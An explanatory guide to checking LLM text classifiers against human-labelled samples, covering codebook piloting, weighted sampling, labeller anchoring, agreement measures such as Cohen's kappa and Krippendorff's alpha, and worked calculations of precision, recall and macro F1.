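# Validating LLM text classifiers against human labels: F1 scores, run-to-run variability and temperature settings

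## Using a language model to sort texts, and what there is to check it against

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a piece of text will continue. If a user gives the model a newspaper article and a list of defined categories, and asks which category fits, the continuation it produces can serve as a label for the article. A model used this way is called an LLM classifier.

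LLM classifiers now do much of the sorting that trained students and paid online workers used to do. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, say that social science, content moderation and the preparation of training data increasingly depend on them. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 assigned the sentences of research-article introductions to ten rhetorical steps, and the researchers scored its labels against expert labels on 32 introductions. A human-labelled sample like this is usually the only check available, since the point of using a model is to avoid having people read the whole collection.

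### One text, from codebook to label

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) includes one classification in full. The text is a short news report from Pakistan about Shia schoolboys who demonstrated to demand the release of a detained student. After talks with the police, they were about to disperse when they met Rangers, a paramilitary force, at a barricade, and scuffles and firing followed.

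The categories come from a codebook, the document of definitions and decision rules that human labellers work from. This one has twelve categories of political violence, and two of them, riot and violent political demonstration, involve a violent crowd. The codebook separates them with a rule that neither side in a riot can normally be a state force, so a political crowd that ends up fighting the police belongs under violent political demonstration.

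The prompt is everything the model receives as input. Halterman and Keith's prompt opens with an instruction to sort news stories from Pakistan. It then lists the twelve definitions, with clarifications and examples of what fits and what doesn't, followed by the news report. It ends with a reminder to write only the name of one label.

The model then generates text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how freely the software may depart from the most probable token. The model does not look up an answer at any point in this procedure. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) point out in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text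 Annotation* that the result is the most likely continuation, "not necessarily the true or correct label".

Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, generated "VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION". Against the instruction, it then added a paragraph of explanation, which broke off after the word "Therefore". A few lines of ordinary code compared only the beginning of this output with the list of valid labels and recorded the match. The codebook's rule also requires this label, because the Rangers are a state force.

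Other projects ask for a stricter format. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) built a benchmarking tool that sends one item per request, with no memory of earlier items, and reads the label from a named field in a structured answer. They also point out that the instructions are part of what an evaluation tests. If a definition changes or an example is added, the old score no longer applies, even though the model is the same.

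A simpler, invented example makes the arithmetic of such checks easier to follow. A researcher wants to know how much of a newspaper's coverage concerns the economy, health or security, but the archive is far too large to read. The researcher draws 500 articles, and people assign each one to exactly one of the three categories using a short codebook. An LLM classifier then labels the same articles with the same codebook in its prompt. The people's labels are the reference labels, and the 500 articles are the reference sample. A run is one complete pass over all 500 with the same model, prompt and settings. Most articles are easy to classify, but some could fit two categories. For example, a story about a hospital's budget deficit could be labeled economy or health, and the codebook's rule is to label it health.

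### Categories that no fact settles

Some labels are matters of fact, such as who wrote an unsigned essay, which a publisher's archive may show. But no archive shows whether an article is hostile to a minister or alarmed in tone, whether an essay is original, or whether a post is harmful. The hospital story is a mild case of the same problem, because it has no "real" category until somebody writes a rule about hospital budgets.

 

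The running example in the guide by Fang and colleagues also depends on a written rule. It rates how specific a student's study goal is, on a scale from 0 to 2. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. A student who names the Friday tutorial and promises to read "all the materials" scores 1, and one who promises to read all five articles assigned on the course site scores 2. Another teacher could choose different cutoffs without being wrong.

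Research projects can define the same category differently. Halterman and Keith compare two sources of data on protests. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records demonstrations in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a widely used scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category, so the same rally can count as a protest in one dataset but not the other. Political scientists call the loose everyday idea of a category the background concept and the version a study adopts the systematized concept. Halterman and Keith worry that a model may label by the everyday idea it learned in training even when the study's definition is in its prompt.

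A score against reference labels "measures conformity to an operational definition", as Tichý and colleagues put it. It shows how closely the model's labels match those of particular people applying a particular rule. For a contested category such as hate speech, people may not agree even on the rule. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that models, which tend to agree with one another more than people do, can hide disagreement worth knowing about.

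### Accuracy, reliability and validity

Accuracy here means how often the model's label matches the reference label assigned by people. Researchers often report it as F1, a score that reflects both false positives and false negatives. Reliability means that the procedure gives the same results on repeated trials, the textbook definition that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) adopts. For a classifier, the simplest measure of reliability is the consistency rate, the share of texts that receive the same label in every run. Validity, the hardest of these properties to establish, means that the labels capture the concept the researcher set out to measure.

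A classifier can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Suppose that 60 of the 500 newspaper articles are about hospital budgets, which the codebook places under health, and that the model labels all 60 "economy". Ten runs give identical labels, so the consistency rate is 100 percent. If the model labels every other article correctly, each run matches the reference on 440 of the 500 articles, or 88 percent. The error can be found only by comparing the model's labels with the reference labels, not by adding an eleventh run or taking a majority vote across runs.

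Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, found a much wider gap in real data. They took 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on its AI Act whose senders had also answered a survey. Qwen3.5 scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, about rights and about explainability, in five separate runs. The runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations (a measure of agreement between repeated scores, where 1 is the maximum) above 0.99. The model's scores correlated with the senders' survey answers at 0.03 to 0.18.

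Differences in wording explain much of the mismatch between the model's scores and the survey answers. The prompt asked, in effect, whether the text talked about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. Nearly everyone who mentioned safety also expressed concern, so the scores hardly separated mild worry from strong worry. The model may still have read the submissions correctly, since an organisation may write one thing to a regulator and give a different answer in a survey. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat the survey as the truth, but their result shows that these scores cannot replace the survey answers, however steady the scores are.

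A label can also be true of a real person but unsupported by the text, which Wang and Song call "factually correct but methodologically invalid". They wrote short texts about people who shared the names of 995 public figures. Some of the texts gave no hint of the person's occupation, saying only, for example, that the person had joined a community choir. They instructed the model to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, so the valid answer was "cannot determine". One of the three models they tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the famous namesake's occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the same text carried an invented name. Across occupation, age and country, 98.6 percent of such unsupported labels were correct about the celebrity.

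Human labels offer limited protection here, because a labeller who recognises the name may fill in missing information in the same way. The model and labeller would then agree closely, but the variable would still be contaminated. In Wang and Song's tests, a one-sentence reminder that the person only shared a name with a famous person removed the effect, as did masking the names, though both had drawbacks when the model had to label gender.

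### The debate of 2023 and the turn to validation

ChatGPT was released in November 2022. By the following March, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) had compared it with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs. Both received the same instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles for relevance, topic, stance and framing. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the price.

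In that result, "accuracy" meant agreement with trained research assistants, excluding texts on which the assistants disagreed, which are presumably harder. Averaged over the tasks, two ChatGPT runs gave the same label 91 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 97 percent at temperature 0.2, while the trained assistants agreed with each other 79 percent of the time. But this consistency did not guarantee accuracy. When ChatGPT had to decide whether tweets from January 2023 were relevant to content moderation, a task with two possible answers, only 59 percent of its labels matched the assistants'. It had trouble with tweets about the suspension of specific users, which Gilardi and colleagues attributed to a lack of examples in the prompt.

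Turkopticon, a group that organises Mechanical Turk workers, answered the press coverage within about a week in *Beware the Hype* (2023), whose subtitle denies that ChatGPT had replaced human annotators. The same month, Reiss (2023), in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, reported on 234 German website texts that ChatGPT had sorted into news and not news. When "classify" was replaced with "rate" in the instructions, agreement between the two sets of labels was below 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level and 0.8 is a common threshold for reliable data. Reiss did not compare the labels with human ones, so the study tested only their reliability, but Reiss still advised against using ChatGPT for this work without validation.

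Étienne Ollion and colleagues concluded in a preliminary 2023 review that "evidence about their effectiveness remains partial". *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues, 2023) quotes that review and adds an example. Human labellers agreed well with one another (0.84 on the same alpha scale) when identifying "exemplars", people whom a news story mentions to illustrate its subject. But GPT-4, given a generic prompt and no examples, found as few as one in ten of the tweets that contained one. A category that people find clear may therefore be hard for a model to identify. *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research* (Ollion, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addresses a separate problem, that research depends on models a company owns. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues point out that the company keeps adjusting its models, so a result may be impossible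 to reproduce six months later.

*Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, 2023) showed that GPT-4's performance at labelling text varies too much between tasks to support a general verdict on whether it can do the job. Pangakis and colleagues had GPT-4 repeat 27 labelling tasks from published social science. The data came from password-protected archives or directly from the original researchers, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The median F1 was 0.707, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.97, and two tasks on the same dataset could differ by more than 0.5. In nine of the 27 tasks, the model either missed more than half of the texts that belonged in the category or was wrong about more than half of those it put there. Pangakis and colleagues concluded that researchers must validate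 each task separately, and they expected this to remain true with better models because people would still write ambiguous instructions.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested 13 of them on tasks from 14 political science studies and labelled the same texts themselves. All but the oldest model agreed with the three human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. The coders had no training or practice round, so a well-trained team might have agreed with one another more. Even so, the result weakens the case for counting every mismatch as the model's mistake, since the person may have erred or the text may support both readings. Nakamura and colleagues still advise researchers to label a small random sample by hand before running any model on the full collection, mainly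 to find out whether the codebook works.

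## Drawing and labelling the human reference sample

Validating an LLM classifier follows most of the established routine for labelling texts by hand. Researchers write and test a codebook, draw a sample of texts, have at least two people label it separately, measure their agreement, and resolve their disagreements. Using a language model adds two risks. Labellers who see the model's answers tend to adopt them, and its training data may include published labels.

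### Writing and piloting the codebook

Gaps in a codebook tend to show only when two people use it. In the newspaper example, a pilot might have two people label 50 articles that will not be part of the final sample. One may file a cyberattack on a bank under security while the other files it under economy. The researcher then adds a rule for attacks on companies, and the same two people try the revised codebook on another 50 articles. The rounds can stop once the remaining disagreements come from slips or from articles that support two readings, rather than from gaps in the rules.

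Agreement between annotators in the pilot also helps set expectations for the model. In Fang and colleagues' study-goal example, four annotators with doctoral-level expertise reached an agreement score above 0.85, so it was reasonable to hope for a similar score from an LLM. If people using the same rules agree only moderately, it makes little sense to demand near-perfect agreement from the model. Fang and colleagues also recommend checking whether the texts contain the information needed to label them. Social media posts, for example, often give too few cues about the writer's personality for any labeller to judge it.

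A pilot can also supply test questions. Before the main experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 15 online workers label the same 19 excerpts from recorded conversations. Agreement was low to medium, depending on the label. The researchers then chose a few excerpt-and-label pairs on which 13 or 14 of the 15 workers had agreed, and mixed these into the main task to check that later workers understood it.

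### Choosing the labellers

The labellers may be experts in the subject, students, or crowd workers such as those on Mechanical Turk. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) compared experts with students on 210 Spanish news articles about a programme to pay off towns' debts to their suppliers. One question was whether an article criticised the municipal government. One of the researchers and a second reader agreed on 91.4 percent of the articles, although the second reader had seen the researcher's answers, which may have raised the figure. Two students who read the same article agreed only 58 percent of the time.

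The students attended a well-regarded university, and most were Spanish citizens. But each read only three articles, and their accuracy peaked on the second, which suggests that they learned at first and then tired. Fatigue and lack of practice may therefore explain part of the gap, along with lack of expertise. Crowd workers can be less consistent than trained students. In the 2023 ChatGPT study by Gilardi and colleagues, the trained assistants agreed with each other 79 percent of the time, while the Mechanical Turk workers agreed 56 percent of the time.

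Experts also make mistakes. Bermejo and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Petter Törnberg in which the task was to identify the party of the politician who wrote a tweet, which can be checked. A majority vote of political scientists was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 93.4 percent for GPT-4. When a category has no checkable answer, the choice of labellers partly determines what the category means. Experts suit a category that requires background knowledge, such as whether a critic belongs to the opposition, while a broad crowd may suit one that depends on ordinary readers' reactions, such as whether a post seems insulting.

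### Drawing the texts

In a simple random sample, every text in the collection has the same chance of selection. Scores from such a sample describe the whole collection without any correction, and the researcher can draw it before running a model. Its weakness is rare categories. Suppose that the newspaper archive holds 100,000 articles and that about 4 percent of them concern security. A random sample of 500 would contain about 20 security articles, which is very few to judge the model on. (A later section covers how many texts to label.)

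Alternatively, the researcher can run the model first and sample articles by their predicted label. Here the model labels 4,000 articles "security" and the other 96,000 "economy" or "health". The researcher draws 200 articles from the first group and 300 from the second, and people label all 500 without knowing which group an article came from.

| Model's label | Articles in the archive | Articles drawn | Security, according to people | Weight |
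|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 4,000 | 200 | 150 | 20 |
| Economy or health | 96,000 | 300 | 3 | 320 |

The sample now contains 153 security articles instead of about 20, for the same amount of work. Precision, the share of the model's "security" articles that people also label security, is 150 out of 200, or 75 percent. This figure needs no correction, because all 200 articles come from one group and had the same chance of being selected.

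Recall is the share of all security articles that the model found. The researcher drew one in 20 of the articles that the model called security and only one in 320 of the rest, so estimating recall requires weighting each sampled article by the inverse of its chance of selection. The sample contains 153 security articles, of which the model found 150. Those 150 represent 150 × 20 = 3,000 articles in the archive, and the three it missed represent 3 × 320 = 960. Recall is therefore 3,000 out of 3,960, or about 76 percent. Without the weights it would come out at 98 percent, because the sample contains far too few of the model's misses.

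Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, and *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) applies it to testing models. It works only if every text had some chance of selection. A researcher who checks only the articles that the model labelled as security can compute precision but cannot estimate recall, which is why *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises sampling the non-detections as well.

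A drawback of weighting, as *Agile Modeling* (2023) points out, is that texts from a very large group carry extremely large weights. In the example, a single missed article counts for 320. If the labellers had found two missed articles instead of three, the estimate of recall would have been 82 percent, and with four it would have been 70 percent. A simple random sample of 500 would have contained about five missed articles, so the two-group design does not make the recall estimate any steadier. It does improve the estimate of precision and supply more security articles to study.

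A finer division reduces the spread of recall estimates. If the model gives a probability with each label, the researcher can split the articles into several probability bands and draw more heavily from those where the model was unsure, since most of the misses should be there. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulates this design for texts that mention wages, with 60 texts from each of ten bands and 1,000 repetitions. Average recall was 0.95 with both random sampling and the weighted bands, but the bands reduced the spread of the estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. The spread for precision fell less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

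*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that sorting with a poor classifier makes the estimate less efficient but cannot bias it, because people still decide every label. A researcher whose model returns only a label could therefore sort the remaining articles with a keyword list, putting those that mention police or soldiers in a separate band. For the same reason, a researcher can use a sample drawn with one model's labels to score another model, as long as they keep the weights.

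*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) shows that rare categories remain difficult even with this method. The team used LLMs to search records of AI agents' test sessions for flaws in the tests, such as broken tools. They wanted about 100 confirmed flaws of each type, which would require people to read about 1,000 randomly drawn sessions if one in ten had the flaw. They instead aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged sessions from each test and weighted the results, but still struggled to reach 100 confirmed flaws. GPT-5.4's estimated recall for broken tools was 0.74, with a 95 percent interval from 0.42 to 1.00.

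Fang and colleagues advise roughly balancing the categories in the labelled set so that a few common ones do not dominate the evaluation. They also suggest sampling separately by period or source if the study will compare them. Both suggestions are sensible, but the overall scores from a sample balanced this way need weighting to describe the whole collection.

### Labelling without the model's answers

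Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A labeller who finds the model's label, "health", already filled in beside an article may accept it, even if they would have chosen "economy" on a blank form. This makes the test circular, because the researcher is scoring the model partly against its own answers.

Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect with 410 crowd workers. In the main part of the experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from New York conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination, and five people labelled each excerpt from a list of 20 labels. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and could accept or ignore them. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the majority labels of the unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the gain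 came entirely from the change in the human labels. The suggestions did not make the workers any faster.

Anchoring also changed the conclusions drawn from the labels. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which a speaker based the vaccination decision on data. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which moved this motive from the least common in its group to a tie for second most common.

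Suggestions from a different model would not remove the problem. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama 3.1's labels had an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, but only 0.44 against the unaided workers' labels. The two models' labels were more like each other than like the workers', so labels anchored on one model's suggestions would probably inflate the other's score. Fang and colleagues list having a strong LLM, preferably a different one, draft the reference labels for people to verify as a way to save time. Schroeder and colleagues' results are a good reason not to do this for a sample meant to validate a model.

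Expertise does not seem to protect against anchoring either. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy specialists to assign topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. The model's precision was 44 percent against the labels the specialists made unaided and 71 percent against those they made while seeing its suggestions. They also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions. The comparison covers only four interviews, and the gain in precision ranged from 3 to 54 points across them, so the average is a rough guide at best.

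The design of the task can make anchoring worse. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Those who had to do extra work to correct a wrong figure accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Labellers have even more room to go along with a suggestion when a category is open to interpretation than when the right answer is in a table.

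*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), however, concludes that students remained critical of the labels suggested to them. They accepted about 70 percent of the suggestions, and the rate did not rise as they went on. This steady rate shows that their trust did not grow, but it does not show which labels they would have chosen unaided.

Model suggestions can also correct annotators' oversights. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) sorted short texts by what they reveal about the speaker, and the model identified an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian as a sign of a vegetarian speaker, which the annotators had missed. The annotators saw the model's output only after making their first judgement. A validation can use the same order if the researcher also reports the score against the first labels. If annotators reconsider only the texts where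 they disagree with the model, every label they change to match the model raises its score, while errors they share with it stay hidden.

*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes a careful version of blind labelling, used to check a classifier that searched more than five million Texas police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. The classifier, Jev, returns probabilities and writes no text, but the checking procedure would suit an LLM equally well. The human readers saw only the reports, in shuffled order and without the model's probabilities. Shuffling matters when the sample comes from groups defined by the model's output, because a reader who saw all the likely cases first would soon guess how the model had classified them. In the final test by Mohl and colleagues, by contrast, the people grading the sessions could see the model's output, so their agreement with it may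 be somewhat too high.

### Measuring agreement between labellers

Suppose that two people, A and B, each label 200 articles for whether they concern security.

| | B: yes | B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **A: yes** | 30 | 18 |
| **A: no** | 12 | 140 |

The two annotators agree on 170 of the 200 articles, so their raw agreement is 0.85. Raw agreement can be high by luck here, because most articles are plainly not about security and two people who usually answered "no" would often agree. Of the 60 articles that at least one annotator labelled "yes", they agreed on only half.

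Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck. A said "yes" to 48 articles, or 24 percent, and B to 42, or 21 percent. If they had handed out these shares of labels at random, both would have said "yes" to 0.24 × 0.21 = 0.05 of the articles and "no" to 0.76 × 0.79 = 0.60. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.65. Kappa is then the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

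kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha calculates the expected disagreement from all the labellers' labels pooled together. A and B together gave 90 "yes" and 310 "no" labels. Two labels drawn at random from these 400 would differ about 35 percent of the time, while A and B actually differed on 15 percent of the articles. Alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.35, which again comes to 0.57. The two measures are usually close in a simple case like this one, but alpha also handles more than two labellers and texts that some of them skipped. For ordered categories such as a 0 to 2 scale, it can count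 a difference of two steps as worse than a difference of one.

Both measures depend on how common the category is. If A and B had agreed on 85 percent of the articles and each had said "yes" to half of them, kappa would have been 0.70. If each had said "yes" to a tenth, with the same 85 percent agreement, kappa would have been 0.17. A sample with extra security articles can therefore give a higher kappa than the whole archive would, even if the labellers are equally careful.

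Researchers usually compare the result with a customary threshold. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, asked for at least 0.8 and accepted values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions. In *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed a scale on which 0.57 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", though they acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Ron Artstein and Massimo Poesio reported in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) that only values above 0.8 had coincided with labels of reasonable quality in their own projects, but they doubted that one cutoff could suit every purpose.

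The mathematics doesn't set a threshold, and the tolerable amount of disagreement depends on what the labels are for. Thresholds for raw agreement are even harder to justify. Bermejo and colleagues cite 70 percent as a level commonly considered acceptable, but with the mix of labels that A and B gave, 70 percent agreement would mean a kappa of only 0.14.

Agreement scores also depend on which texts are included. The two main readers in the police-report study reached a kappa of 0.944 on the 212 reports where both gave a definite answer. Rafe and Das disclose that they excluded 17 others because at least one reader was unsure. The two readers gave opposite answers on only five reports, but kappa would have been lower if "unsure" had counted as an answer.

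### Settling disagreements and keeping the original labels

Computing a single score usually requires one reference label per text. A vote among the labellers is quick and keeps their judgements independent, but it requires an odd number of labellers for a yes/no category, and the outcome depends on how large a majority is required. In the unaided part of Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the crowd confirmed 40 percent of GPT-4's labels when three of the five workers had to agree. The share fell to 24 percent when four had to agree and to 8 percent when all five did.

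Discussion takes longer but can show why labellers disagreed. One labeller may have missed a sentence, for example, and the answer becomes clear when the other points to it. But a confident or senior person can also sway the others. When the first two readers differed, Bermejo and colleagues had more team members read the article and discuss it until they reached a consensus. Rafe and Das used a third method, in which the study lead decided the five opposite answers by the written criteria.

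Whichever method they choose, researchers should store each person's original label next to the final one. Agreement can be computed only from the original labels, because everyone agrees after the discussion. The original labels also show which texts people found hard to label, and a later section uses this information to interpret the model's score.

### Separate texts for improving the prompt and for the final score

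The first prompt rarely works as well as it could. The researcher looks at the model's errors on a set of labelled texts, called the development set, then rewrites a definition or adds an example and tries again. The final score has to come from a test set of other labelled texts that the researcher did not use when revising the prompt.

A prompt can fit the quirks of the texts used to improve it. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on 100 articles, and each prompt would label 80 percent of the whole archive correctly. By luck, some will score above 80 percent on these articles and some below. If the prompts' errors were unrelated, the best would score about 87 percent. The researcher would choose that prompt and report 87 percent, although it is no better than the others. Prompts for the same task tend to make similar errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but detecting it requires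 texts that were not used to improve or choose the prompt.

Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, followed this procedure with GPT-4 for each of the 27 social science tasks. They used 250 human-labelled texts to find errors and revise the prompt, and scored the revised prompt on 1,000 others. One round of revision usually brought a modest improvement, mostly in precision. They note that if a revision fundamentally changes the definition of a category, people may have to label the texts again, because the existing labels follow the old definition.

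The test set is a fair test only if nobody uses it to make choices. If a researcher changes the prompt after a disappointing final score and scores the same texts again, those texts have become development texts. Examples in the prompt must also come from outside the test set. Fang and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand what level of agreement is good enough for the planned analysis, which also gives the researcher a reason to stop revising.

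### Public datasets and training data

Using a published dataset with human labels is cheaper than labelling a new sample, but the dataset may have been part of the internet text used to train the LLM, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model can reproduce labels it has in effect memorised, and will then do worse on new texts. Outsiders cannot check many commercial models for contamination because the companies do not publish their training data.

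To reduce this risk, Pangakis and Wolken used only password-protected or privately supplied data. The texts, many of them social media posts, may well have been in GPT-4's training data, but the labels almost certainly were not. Labels that a project creates for its own sample have the same advantage until someone publishes them.

Pangakis and Wolken tested the GPT-4 of 2023, which newer models have long overtaken. Its median F1 was 0.707, with a median recall of 0.83 and a median precision of 0.65, so it more often put too many texts in a category than too few. It did well on tasks close to summarising and poorly on those that required cultural knowledge, such as telling national, racial and religious identities apart. Pangakis and Wolken suggest that earlier studies may have found higher scores because of memorisation, but they did not test this directly, and their own tasks may have been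 harder.

They also compared GPT-4 with BERT, an older and much smaller language model that has to be trained on labelled examples for each task. GPT-4 outperformed BERT on 18 of the 27 tasks when BERT was trained on 250 examples, but BERT trained on 1,000 examples outperformed GPT-4 on 10 of the 14 tasks that had enough labelled texts. At the time, a researcher who had paid for a large human-labelled sample could often get better labels by training a small model on part of it than by using GPT-4.

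For 21 of the tasks, the original studies reported how well their human labellers agreed. GPT-4 scored poorly where agreement was low, but high agreement was only a weak sign that it would do well.

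## Computing precision, recall and macro-averaged F1

The researcher counts how often the model's labels match the reference labels in the test set. Suppose the 500 newspaper articles are a simple random sample from an archive where security stories are more common than in the sampling example. People labelled 300 articles economy, 150 health and 50 security. A confusion matrix shows how many articles from each of these groups the model assigned to each label.

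| Reference label | Model: economy | Model: health | Model: security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 280 | 15 | 5 | 300 |
| Health | 12 | 132 | 6 | 150 |
| Security | 14 | 8 | 28 | 50 |
| Total | 306 | 155 | 39 | 500 |

The diagonal cells count the articles on which the model agrees with the reference. They add up to 440 of the 500 articles, so accuracy is 0.88. The other cells count errors, such as the 14 security articles that the model labelled economy. Some authors put the model's labels in the rows instead, so it is worth checking which labels are in the rows of a published matrix.

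### Precision, recall and F1 for one category

The calculation for a single category uses three counts. For security, the true positives (TP) are the 28 articles that both the people and the model put in that category. The false positives (FP) are the 5 + 6 = 11 articles that only the model put there, and the false negatives (FN) are the 14 + 8 = 22 that only the people put there.

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 28/39 = 0.718

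recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 28/50 = 0.560

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 56/89 = 0.629

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. A model that labeled every article "security" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 would be 0.18.

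The formula leaves out the 439 articles that neither the people nor the model labeled as security. Leaving them out is usually an advantage for a rare category, because most of them are easy to rule out and counting them would make any model look good.

| Category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.915 | 0.933 | 0.924 |
| Health | 0.852 | 0.880 | 0.866 |
| Security | 0.718 | 0.560 | 0.629 |
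| Unweighted mean | 0.828 | 0.791 | 0.806 |

### Averaging over the categories

Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the three F1 scores, 0.806. Each category's score has a weight of one third, so the 50 security articles together count as much as the 300 economy articles. Weighted F1 multiplies each category's score by its share of the reference labels and comes to 0.877. Micro F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives across categories before applying the F1 formula. Each of the 60 errors is a false positive for one category and a false negative for another, so micro F1 is 880/(880 + 60 + 60) = 0.88. Micro F1 equals accuracy when every text has exactly one reference label and one model label.

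A model that labelled all 500 articles "economy" would have an accuracy of 0.60, a weighted F1 of 0.45 and a macro F1 of 0.25. Accuracy is the right figure for estimating how often a randomly chosen label from the archive will match a human one. Macro F1 suits a study that compares categories or depends on a rare one. If a study is only about security coverage, the figures to report are the precision, recall and F1 for security, and the scores for the other two categories hardly matter.

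Weighted F1 is harder to justify. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy, which it usually resembles. An additional error can also sometimes raise weighted F1.

Researchers rarely explain their choice of measure. Opitz read 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of contests in language processing, and found that macro F1 was the most common measure. About three quarters of the papers gave no argument for their measure or said only that it was standard. The choice of measure can decide which system wins a contest. In a 2017 contest to sort tweets by sentiment, the organisers ranked 37 systems by average recall. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 88, 51 and 65 percent for the three categories. The system in fifth place had the highest accuracy and much more even recalls, between 64 and 70 percent.

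### The two formulas called macro F1

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, showed that researchers use "macro F1" for two calculations. One is the mean of the category F1 scores, 0.806 in the example. The other averages precision and recall over the categories, giving 0.828 and 0.791, and then takes the harmonic mean of those averages, 0.809.

Opitz and Burst proved that the second result is never lower than the first, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every category. They are close here because precision and recall differ substantially only for security. They differ widely when a model assigns some categories too often and others too rarely, which gives the first group high recall and low precision and the second group the reverse.

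Opitz and Burst give an extreme case with 10,200 texts in two categories, A and B. The model labels all 100 texts in A correctly, but it also assigns 10,000 of the 10,100 texts in B to A. Category A has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.01, while category B has a recall of about 0.01 and a precision of 1. Both F1 scores are 0.02, and so is their mean. But average precision and average recall are both 0.505, so the second formula gives a score of 0.505 even though the model labels only about 2 percent of the texts correctly. The gap between the two formulas' scores can approach 0.5 with two categories and 0.44 with three.

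The two formulas can also rank the same classifiers differently. Opitz reports that one team in a 2023 contest learned too late that the organisers were averaging precision and recall across categories before calculating F1. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the category F1 scores, and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used.

The *f1_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, also computes the mean of the category scores when the user selects the "macro" average. It can apply sampling weights, so that each article adds its weight to the confusion matrix instead of 1.

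The function's default setting is for yes/no tasks and returns only the F1 for the "yes" category. If the task were only to decide whether an article concerns security, F1 would be 0.629 for "yes" and 0.964 for "no", and the macro F1 of the two would be 0.796. A paper on a yes/no task should therefore specify which F1 it reports.

### Categories with few texts or none

Macro F1 can depend heavily on a few texts. In palewi.re's *Evaluation*, a chapter of a data-journalism course, an LLM sorts 168 payees into bars, hotels, restaurants and other businesses. Accuracy is 0.93, but macro F1 is only 0.80.

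| Category | Payees | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 112 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Restaurant | 36 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Hotel | 18 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bar | 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

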